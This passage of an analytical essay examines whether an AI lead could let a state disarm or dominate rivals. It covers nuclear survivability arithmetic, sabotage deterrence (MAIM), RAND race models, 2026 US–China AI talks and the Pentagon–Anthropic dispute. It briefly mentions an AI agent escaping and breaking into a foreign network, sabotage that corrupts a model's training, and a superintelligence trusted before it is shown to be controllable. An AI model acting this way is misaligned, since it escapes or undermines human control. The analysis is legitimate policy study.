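|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | 343 | 221 |
| Long-range missiles on trucks | 132 | 188 |
| Intermediate-range missiles on trucks | 300 | 100 |
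| Missiles on six submarines | 72 | 72 |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads for missiles nearing service | – | 19 |

China has built more silos than it has armed. Kristensen and Korda assign only 150 warheads to its 320 newest silos. If each of those warheads has its own missile, about 311 targets could threaten the American mainland: 150 missiles in the new silos, 23 in older silos, 132 on trucks, and six submarines.

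Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China normally keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, away from the missiles, with perhaps 34 on launchers. They think President Xi is unlikely to give the missile force warheads in peacetime because he has purged its commanders. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues think that is possible, but China would have to add about 95 a year, nearly five times as many as it added in 2025.

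Russia's arsenal is much larger than China's. Russia has 13 missile submarines and about 4,400 warheads, of which it has deployed about 1,800. The American stockpile has 3,700 warheads. An American government that wanted to dominate the world would have to disarm Russia too, even though Russia is not a leading AI power.

### The arithmetic of survivors

Suppose China has 300 targets that could retaliate, and the attacker destroys each one with probability *p*, whatever happens to the others. Then:

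average number of survivors = 300 × (1 − *p*)

chance that none survives = *p*^300

| Chance of destroying each target | Average survivors | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

Few military operations succeed 99% of the time, and even a 99% success rate against a nuclear arsenal would almost certainly leave some weapons for retaliation. A single surviving warhead could do enormous damage. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists most Chinese long-range warheads at 425 kilotons, nearly 30 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A surviving submarine would carry 12 of these warheads.

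Missile defence would improve the attacker's odds. If interceptors stopped 90% of the surviving missiles, each target with a 1% chance of surviving would have a 0.1% chance of hitting back, and the chance of no retaliation would rise from 5% to 74%. An attacker could therefore combine an imperfect strike with an imperfect defence, although the defence would have to cope with all 12 missiles from a surviving submarine.

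The formula also assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently, which they would not. Suppose the 1% failure rate comes entirely from one shared fault, such as the same guidance error in every attacking missile. The average is still three survivors, but complete success becomes more likely and failure far worse, with a 99% chance that none survives and a 1% chance that all 300 do.

It also limits how sure the attacker can be. If there is a 5% chance that China has fooled the tracking system, or will discover the plan and launch first, the chance of complete success can't exceed 95%, however accurate the missiles are. In that 5% of cases, China might fire dozens or hundreds of warheads.

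The defender's weapons also share weaknesses. China's stored warheads are an example, because a surprise attack in peacetime could concentrate on the storage sites instead of hunting for every launcher. China could remove this weakness in a crisis by moving the warheads to the missiles, so it matters most in an attack without warning.

### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic waves. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean distorts it and adds noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater.

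AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals that people would miss. Winter-Levy describes a system that combines sonar, magnetic sensors that detect a steel hull, satellite radar, intercepted messages and reports from underwater drones. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the most detailed recent case that this could work. A moving submarine sometimes leaves a slight wake on the surface, which radar satellites can detect through cloud and darkness. Satellites with lasers could find even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Pimpale accepts that satellites would provide only occasional sightings, and that underwater drones would have to follow the submarines in between.

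The country that owns the submarines can respond by jamming the sensors, attacking the drones, or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon relays a suggestion that China could keep missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, far inland, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

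Most of these arguments fit the American fleet better than the Chinese one. China has only six missile submarines and probably keeps one or two at sea, so an attacker could watch the exits from their base instead of searching the Pacific. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when Soviet submarines had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. China's newest submarine missiles have a range of more than 9,000 kilometres, so the submarines can stay closer to home, where the Chinese navy can protect them. Still, China would be unwise to rely on its submarines alone.

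### Tracking missiles on trucks

China's truck-mounted missiles are a harder target. They can hide under bridges and netting or in tunnels, and move in short bursts at night. Even after a satellite spots one, it can drive away before a missile arrives. If the attacker then loses sight of it, the area in which it could be is at most:

area = π × (speed × time)²

A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres after 30 minutes, the flight time of a long-range missile. After ten minutes, the area is only 140 square kilometres. A faster attack therefore helps the attacker a great deal, and so does a tracking system that can keep watching the truck and redirect the missile in flight. But if the truck drives twice as fast, the area is four times as large.

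AI already sorts through images well. The United States probably has far more data from satellites, aircraft and intercepted messages than its analysts can examine, and China displays its launchers at parades, which provides pictures for training AI. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the search area enormously. An attacker that could not follow every launcher would have to bombard the places where the launchers might be, so a smaller area would require fewer warheads.

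Cheap countermeasures could undo much of this. China could cover long stretches of road with netting or build dummy launchers. Five dummies for each long-range launcher would raise the number of vehicles to follow from 132 to 792. In a war, China could also shoot down the satellites. AI might also help the side hiding its launchers. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI could make deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine".

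Tracking trucks is still where a short American lead could matter most, because better software could use data that satellites already collect. Winter-Levy points out that China would see thousands of new satellites or sensors but might not notice that American software had become better at analyzing existing images. China might then delay countermeasures that would have worked.

### Striking silos

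Silos can't move, and satellites can find them, so their protection is concrete and steel. To destroy one, a warhead has to land very close. The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of its energy:

destructive radius ∝ yield^(1/3)

An attacker that halves its average miss distance can therefore use a warhead one-eighth as powerful. Pimpale expects future missiles to miss by only a few metres, so very small warheads would be enough and would produce little fallout. He estimates that such an attack could kill tens of thousands instead of millions. He thinks this would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons, though a leader would still have to order hundreds of nuclear explosions on another country's territory.

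China's half-empty silo fields complicate the attack. An attacker that didn't know which silos were empty would have to hit all 343, which would take 686 warheads at two per silo. The United States has about 1,370 warheads on its ballistic missiles, so about half would go to the silos alone. It has more in storage, but loading them would take time and might alert China.

China could also fire its missiles before the attack arrived. Kristensen and Korda report that, according to the Pentagon, Chinese satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre in three to four minutes. That would leave China about 25 minutes before a missile from the United States landed. Pimpale suggests that the United States could use low-flying missiles from submarines, which could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes and leave China about six minutes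 to respond. But two of China's three new silo fields, in Gansu and Xinjiang, are more than 2,000 kilometres from the open sea, so these missiles would take longer to reach them.

AI adds less here than in the search for submarines and trucks, because people can already build very accurate missiles. It might help most by confusing the warning system for a few minutes.

### Cutting the chain of command

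Nuclear weapons are useless if nobody can order their launch, so an attacker could try to kill the leaders, destroy the command posts or break into the networks that carry the order. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken command and control, and also the hardest to assess from outside.

The AI Security Institute's tests show that current models can break into a well-secured company network without help, but nobody was defending the network during those tests. Nuclear powers protect their command networks with unusual care. They use several networks with different software, and some of the equipment isn't digital. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Fearon adds that governments could disconnect these systems from outside networks more thoroughly and authenticate orders with printed tables of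 random codes.

An intruder could not test the attack either, since a test might look like the start of a nuclear war. If the attack succeeded, its effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons before engineers restored the links.

A country might retaliate even after its government is destroyed. British submarine commanders carry sealed letters from the prime minister to open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch its missiles if the leadership appeared to have been destroyed.

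China may be more vulnerable to this kind of attack than Britain or Russia. It keeps warheads and missiles apart in peacetime, so its forces need time and working communications before they can fire most of the missiles. An attack that delayed orders by an hour could matter a great deal. China could reduce this danger by giving commanders armed missiles and permission to use them, but this would increase the risk of accidental or unauthorised launch.

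### Stopping the missiles that are left

Missile defence has to detect the launch, follow perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit the right ones, all within 30 minutes. The attacker can add cheap decoys that look like warheads to radar and heat sensors. Winter-Levy says the United States might spend $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system able to stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

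Pimpale argues that AI would make missile defense cheaper. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. Much of the price of military hardware goes to engineers, managers and paperwork, which AI could largely replace. If an interceptor cost only $100,000, adding interceptors would cost less than adding missiles.

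That example requires interceptors to become 100 times cheaper, while Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware. After a tenfold fall, each interceptor would cost as much as the missile. The example also requires that AI save the country building missiles nothing, which is unlikely if China is seven months behind.

Interceptors in space circle the Earth, so most are out of range when a missile is launched. If only one in 100 was close enough, a country would need 100 interceptors for each missile launched at the same time. At $100,000 per interceptor, that would again cost $10 million per missile. A first strike would leave fewer missiles to stop, so defence makes more sense as part of an attack than as a shield against a full arsenal.

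A country can also bypass good missile defenses. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross oceans. Fearon suggests that a desperate government could hide small nuclear bombs in an enemy's cities in advance, and notes that smugglers bring in large amounts of drugs despite great efforts to stop them. A hidden bomb would be hard to control and its discovery could start a war, but a leader planning a first strike would have to consider that there might be one in their own cities.

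### What even a superintelligence might not manage

Fearon's broader argument starts from three things no machine could do: break the laws of physics, predict an order that depended on a private coin toss before somebody sent it, or reliably forecast the outcome of thousands of linked events for which no test data exist. A disarming strike would depend on a very large number of such events, from sensor readings to rocket engines. Geist goes further, arguing that combining the sensor data may be mathematically intractable for any computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far, and an attacker might be satisfied with a good approximation.

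Fearon's one large concession is that he sees no defence against AI that could control the minds of an enemy's leaders or officers, although he adds that nuclear deterrence might then be one of the smaller problems. Rendall and colleagues object to making such predictions at all. They write that asking how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

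The gorilla comparison is a fair warning against certainty, in Aschenbrenner's forecast as much as in Fearon's. But if the AI's plan were beyond human understanding, as the comparison suggests, a president would have to rely on the AI's own assessment that it would work, and would be trusting the AI with the country's survival before anyone had shown that it was under control.

A stronger objection to Fearon is that a government would have to take nearly all his countermeasures before the attack. Winter-Levy therefore compares how fast AI gives the leader new abilities with how fast the threatened country adapts. If the leader is faster, the threatened country is vulnerable for a time. The Soviet navy, for example, was slow to make its submarines quieter, which gave American submarines an advantage for years.

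A lead of seven months would probably leave little time to disarm China. Pimpale expects the savings that make his projects possible to come by the mid-2030s, and the United States plans to launch the first satellite of its new radar constellation in 2028. China would see such projects coming and have years to respond with better AI of its own. But intelligence analysis or hacking could improve much faster. The strongest case for Aschenbrenner's view is therefore a surprise attack with existing weapons and much better information, before China had dispersed its warheads. That is possible, but it's a much weaker claim than that the leader could disarm any rival at will.

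### Would a leader ever be sure enough to act?

Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe the claim, and then whether to risk American cities by acting on it.

Testing would provide only limited reassurance. To be 95% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts, a country would need about 3,000 successful trials in a row. It could practise against its own submarines and trucks, and could check some of the system's predictions about where Chinese ones would turn up. But China would have good reason to save its best tricks for a real war, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack.

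Some strategists would accept less than complete success. Under classic deterrence theory, an attack that destroyed 90% of China's warheads would still be a disaster, because 62 would remain. But American policy has also long aimed for "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If China believed that the United States could limit the damage to that extent, American threats would become more credible. An AI lead could therefore change the outcome of a crisis even if no one fired a missile.

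How much it would shift depends on how much risk leaders accept. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, describes an optimistic school that thinks even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. Washington's restraint during the American nuclear monopoly gives this view some support, though the small US stockpile may also explain that restraint. Winter-Levy adds that American leaders did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor.

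A leader might act anyway if the alternative looked worse. A president who believed that China was about to launch a nuclear attack or build an uncontrollable superintelligence might accept a 74% chance of complete success, even after rejecting the same odds in peacetime.

### Dominating a rival that keeps its weapons

A country with far better AI might try to get its way without disabling its rival's missiles, by offering money, threatening sanctions, spreading propaganda or shutting down power grids. Such pressure has a poor record against nuclear powers. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has little power to make Russia give way on matters Russia considers vital.

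Nuclear weapons protect only some of a country's interests, though. A Chinese threat to destroy New York is believable if the government would otherwise fall, but much less so if China would only lose export markets, influence in Africa or a disputed reef. Fearon accepts that a country with better AI might seize minor territory even from a nuclear power. The country ahead in AI could take many such steps, each too small to be worth a nuclear war, and end up with most of what it wanted outside China's borders.

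The country with the AI lead could also dominate countries that have no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector. Its lead could therefore produce a very unequal world in which China and Russia remained independent but had little influence beyond their borders. That would be an enormous prize, but it would fall short of the complete domination in Bostrom's definition.

Taiwan falls between these cases, since Beijing treats it as a vital interest. If AI helped the United States win a conventional war there, China's leaders would have to choose between defeat and nuclear escalation, so the war could be most dangerous at the point of American victory. Lieber and Press warned in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that deterring nuclear use during conventional wars would be much harder than most analysts believed.

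### Why an unfounded fear is still dangerous

China cannot know how well American AI reads satellite images, and the United States would not tell it. Chinese leaders therefore have to plan for the possibility that their arsenal is more vulnerable than it looks. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state in this position might feel it had to strike first or attack its rival's AI projects before they were finished.

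The countermeasures also carry risks. Trucks that drive faster have more accidents. Submarines that avoid radio contact are harder to call back. Officers with permission to launch can make a mistake that a president would have caught. A government that plans to fire on warning has minutes to decide whether the warning is real. AI-assisted hacking would give it another reason to doubt what its warning systems show.

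China was already moving in this direction before anyone had shown that AI could find its missiles. It has loaded missiles into more than 100 of its new silos, put early-warning satellites into orbit and practised firing before incoming missiles land. Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert cited by Semafor, attributes the expansion largely to a belief in Beijing that looking weak was inviting American pressure. Talk of an AI breakthrough that would make China's weapons useless is likely to strengthen that belief.

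The Institute for Law & AI argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, it argues, every nuclear power will take dangerous steps to preserve its ability to retaliate, whoever is ahead. The second claim is a little too strong, since a leader that disarmed its rival before the rival noticed would face no such response. But an attack that depends on the rival not noticing is a poor basis for a national strategy, especially when American officials say publicly that they are racing for dominance.

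## What could a rival do before the leader's advantage is complete?

A leader needs time to turn a better AI model into power that nobody can resist. In that time, its rival could try to catch up, disrupt the leader's projects, threaten war, or demand a share of the gains. Any of these lowers the expected value of trying to win. Suppose the leader values complete victory at 100, but resistance leaves only a 40% chance of success and adds a 5% chance of a war that the leader values at −500. The expected value of the attempt is then 40 − 25, or 15.

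China's easiest option is to keep catching up. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first if it expected to put the technology to better use. Sabotage would then be counterproductive, since Chinese laboratories can't copy or steal a model that American ones never finish. But catching up makes sense only while Chinese leaders think it is safe to come second. If they believed that the first superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, they would have a strong reason to stop the United States from building it.

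### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this reasoning would deter both countries. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it, so no great power would let another finish building one. Since each could expect the other to sabotage its project, neither would make a serious attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could attack the other and survive.

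"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of increasingly drastic actions, starting with espionage. Next, hackers or blackmailed insiders could secretly corrupt a model's training so that the finished system performed poorly. A state willing to act openly could launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants. The last steps are missile strikes on data centres, which according to the paper would probably be unnecessary, and a wider war.

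The leader would struggle to protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still damage it. The rival could also threaten something else the leader valued.

To keep the stalemate from turning into a war, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that each government make clear which actions it would respond to and how. It also recommends building large data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs consumer services.

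### Seeing the attempt and stopping it

Satellites can easily spot a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are training. Hendrycks and colleagues think spies could find out, since an undiscovered flaw in iPhones or the messaging service Slack would expose most AI companies. Michael Mazarr of RAND is more doubtful. He writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

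Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real attempts were rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that the rival is about to build superintelligence. If analysts detect 90% of real attempts but also raise the alarm in 10% of harmless years, only about a third of their alarms will be real.

The speed of progress creates another problem for MAIM. If progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects, no single month's advance looks dangerous enough to risk a war over. If it is very fast, the leader may build superintelligence before the rival can react, and could then use it to block an attack. The threat works best at speeds in between, which alarm the rival but leave it time to act.

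Stopping the attempt might also require attacks on many targets. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Secret sabotage needs fewer targets, but several American companies are close to the frontier. If China had an 80% chance of crippling each of three leading projects, and the outcomes were independent, it would have only about a 50% chance of crippling all three.

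Secrecy also weakens deterrence. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which helps to hide an attack, but a company that blames a software bug will try again. Sabotage deters only if the victim knows it was attacked, and that knowledge makes retaliation more likely. So covert sabotage seems better suited to delaying a project than to deterring one. A delay can still matter, since a seven-month setback would erase the average American lead if Chinese work continued as before.

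AI may also make covert sabotage harder by improving the leader's security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats to launch missiles and would be dangerously unstable.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

A missile attack on American data centres would be an attack on a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with the other over activity that looks harmless, especially while many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again to stop a rival gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be most likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way.

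Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. This shows that such ideas can reach the highest levels of government, but the United States did not attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China tested its first bomb in 1964.

A country that is losing may be harder to deter. Mueller and two colleagues compare it to a chess player willing to trade a rook for the opponent's queen. If China attacked American data centres and the United States destroyed Chinese ones in return, China might still gain from the exchange. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is another possible target. A war there would hurt both countries but might hurt the one with the larger AI industry more.

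I think MAIM is more convincing as an explanation of why a bid for domination would be dangerous than as a plan for preventing one. An American president could not rule out sabotage or war, but could reasonably hope that China would notice too late, hesitate or fail to stop the bid.

### RAND's model of the race

Governments might also slow down because racing does them more harm than good. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this choice as a game between two identical countries. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risks, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one reaches AGI first.

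The first country gains *A* and the second gains *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war. When its rival holds back, a country gains by accelerating if:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the improvement in its chance of winning, multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. In the examples below, *A* is 100 and *x* is 25%, and the other values are equally invented:

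| Second country's gain (*B*) | Shared cost (*c*) | Each country's payoff if both hold back | Payoff from accelerating alone | Payoff from holding back alone | Each country's payoff if both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 20 | 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| 70 | 10 | 85 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 75 |

With a second prize of 20 and a shared cost of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60 by holding back. Raising the cost to 30 makes it unprofitable to accelerate alone. So does raising the second prize to 70, even though racing is no more dangerous than before. Countries can therefore end up racing because they believe the winner takes everything, when they would hold back if they expected a large second prize.

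Removing the temptation to cheat doesn't guarantee restraint, because in every row a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better to accelerate too. This result depends partly on the assumption, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification, that two racing countries create no more danger than one. In the first row, a second racer that added more than 20 to the cost would do better to hold back.

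The countries in the model also start even, while the United States is ahead. If it already had a 90% chance of being first, and accelerating raised that to 95%, the extra 5 percentage points would be worth only 4 with the first row's prizes, less than the shared cost of 10. By this reasoning, a secure leader has less reason to hurry than one that fears its rival is about to catch up.

In a second version of the game, the countries choose in every round whether to hold back or accelerate, until AGI arrives by chance. Each can hold back as long as the other does, then accelerate permanently if the other cheats. This strategy can sustain restraint if AGI is probably many rounds away and both countries do better in the meantime by holding back than they would if both accelerated. As AGI gets closer, the threat of punishment weakens because less time remains to carry it out. The strategy also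 works only if each country can see what the other is doing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study of further games, Root (2026) finds that shared risks that accumulate could create conditions for cooperation.

### The Rideout proposal

Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), want the United States to prepare for either outcome. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They present the strategy as a means of avoiding disaster on the way to AGI and preserving the country's options afterwards, not of winning the race or slowing it down.

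Mazarr suggests something similar, and also that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He argues that MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first.

However, rideout conflicts with deterrence by sabotage. If the United States protects its data centres better, it can try to build superintelligence with less to fear from China, which gives China more reason to fear the attempt. Mueller acknowledges in the 2025 collection that a country can't make itself as safe as possible while staying vulnerable enough to reassure its rival. He adds that most protective measures do little to help a country attack, so they should alarm China less than new weapons would.

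Frelinger and Mueller's approach of countering new weapons as they appear makes the most sense if AI leads are temporary. It is a reasonable plan when the weapons arrive over several years, but it would offer much less protection against a rival that gained many of them at once.

### A promise the leader cannot easily make

Both countries could gain from a deal, since sabotage and war destroy things they could otherwise share. Suppose the future is worth 100 to the two countries together. If China sabotages the American project, each ends up with 45. If the United States completes the project, it can take 90 and leave China with 10. An equal split would give each 50, which is better for both than sabotage.

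But the United States would have to honour the deal after it no longer needed to. If China expects to be left with 10, it should choose sabotage now, even though both countries would prefer the equal split. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon described it in 1995 as one of the main reasons states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. The same problem weakens Aschenbrenner's proposal that Washington offer China a share of the benefits once American victory is clear, because by then China would have no way to enforce the offer.

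The United States could give China something in advance, perhaps chips or access to models, but it could take them back if it gained complete domination. A leader can make a believable promise more easily when its advantage is less decisive, because a country with only a temporary lead has to worry about what its rival might do later.

Mueller thinks positive incentives work best when the benefits continue for as long as both sides behave well. An American project that included allies might also reassure Beijing if Beijing expected those allies to restrain Washington. He mentions deliberately leaving American AI facilities open to attack, though this would be hard to arrange because several private companies own them.

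Any agreement would also need inspections. In another chapter of the collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why inspecting AI would be harder than inspecting nuclear power. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's other weapons, while someone inspecting an AI facility might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the model. Civilian and military AI are so similar that this would expose both commercial and military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect the code on site and report only whether the facility was obeying the agreement, but both governments would then have to trust those systems.

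Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. That would be useful in later disputes, but it could come too late for an agreement about who builds AGI first.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss these dangers. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in late September 2026, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The clearest result was an agreement to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

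Such a channel could help prevent a war that neither side wants. If a Chinese training run failed suspiciously, or an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese network, officials could at least ask whether it was an attack. But the channel doesn't limit what either country may build. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

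The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

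That account of the military pledge comes only from an interview with Bessent. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Even a detailed, binding version would govern only how the two militaries use AI, leaving both countries free to race for a more powerful system. BigGo Finance also reports that the United States tightened restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, so Washington was still trying to hold China back while it discussed guardrails.

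## If a private laboratory gets there first, has its country won?

The American and Chinese governments negotiate about AI, but companies build it. If OpenAI or Anthropic built the first superintelligence, whether the United States had won would depend on who could decide what the system did, who received the benefits, and who had to answer for any harm. These could be different parties. A government might tax a company's profits without being able to direct its AI, or take the blame for an attack by a system its officials had never seen.

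### The case that a national company is a national asset

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that Washington will take charge well before superintelligence arrives, through some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thinks no start-up can handle it. American police and courts can already reach the laboratories' offices, most of their staff and most of their chips. American governments have also intervened heavily in industry during wartime. Woodrow Wilson's administration ran the country's railways from December 1917 until 1920, and in 1942 car factories switched to making tanks and aircraft.

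The US government also has milder tools. As a large customer, it can write conditions into contracts. Export controls let it decide which foreigners may buy a technology. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make a company fill military orders before its other orders. The government can also buy shares, as it did in 2025 when it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

All of these have limits. A company can turn down a contract, and an export ban doesn't make a company work for the government. Lawyers disagree about whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to supply something it doesn't already sell, such as a model without its usual restrictions. Nationalisation would probably need an act of Congress, since the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills on his own authority in 1952. The Constitution would also require the government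 to compensate the owners, and no law could make the researchers stay.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Trump administration used or threatened to use several of these powers against Anthropic in 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

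That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but still refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do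 any business with it.

Hegseth made a serious argument that a supplier should not have a veto over elected leaders and their officers, who answer for how the country fights. His under secretary, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had expected the military to call the company in real time for an exception to the rules. Anthropic replied that the department makes military decisions, and that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

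The courts have disagreed about the case. In August Lin ruled that the administration had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, though she accepted that the department could choose another supplier. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

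In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) listed as ongoing in November. The company argues that the ruling leaves American businesses open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

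By December the dispute had lasted nine months, two months longer than the average American lead over China. A government that wanted to overrule a laboratory during an intelligence explosion could not wait that long for a final judgment. It would probably act first, as Hegseth did, and the company would have to decide whether to obey while it sued.

The department did not get Claude without restrictions, and MeriTalk reports that it had completed about two-thirds of its move to other systems by June. Anthropic could not set the rules for military AI, because OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Hegseth could do without Claude because competing models were nearly as good. If one laboratory were far ahead of the others, the government's threat to switch suppliers would be much weaker, and it would have a much stronger reason to take the laboratory over.

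Even in 2026, the government didn't want to stop working with Anthropic entirely. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had started using it.

The case also clarified that once a model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The company's restrictions exist only in the contract. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but the government later argued instead that the company might poison a future version.

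The company still controls the next model even if the military controls the one it already has. Seizing the laboratory's weights would not solve this, because the government, like a foreign thief, would still need a way to develop the next model.

### Stopping a company is easier than directing it

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can restrict a model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Kim (2026) reports in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* that Lutnick feared Chinese or Russian military intelligence might exploit the models.

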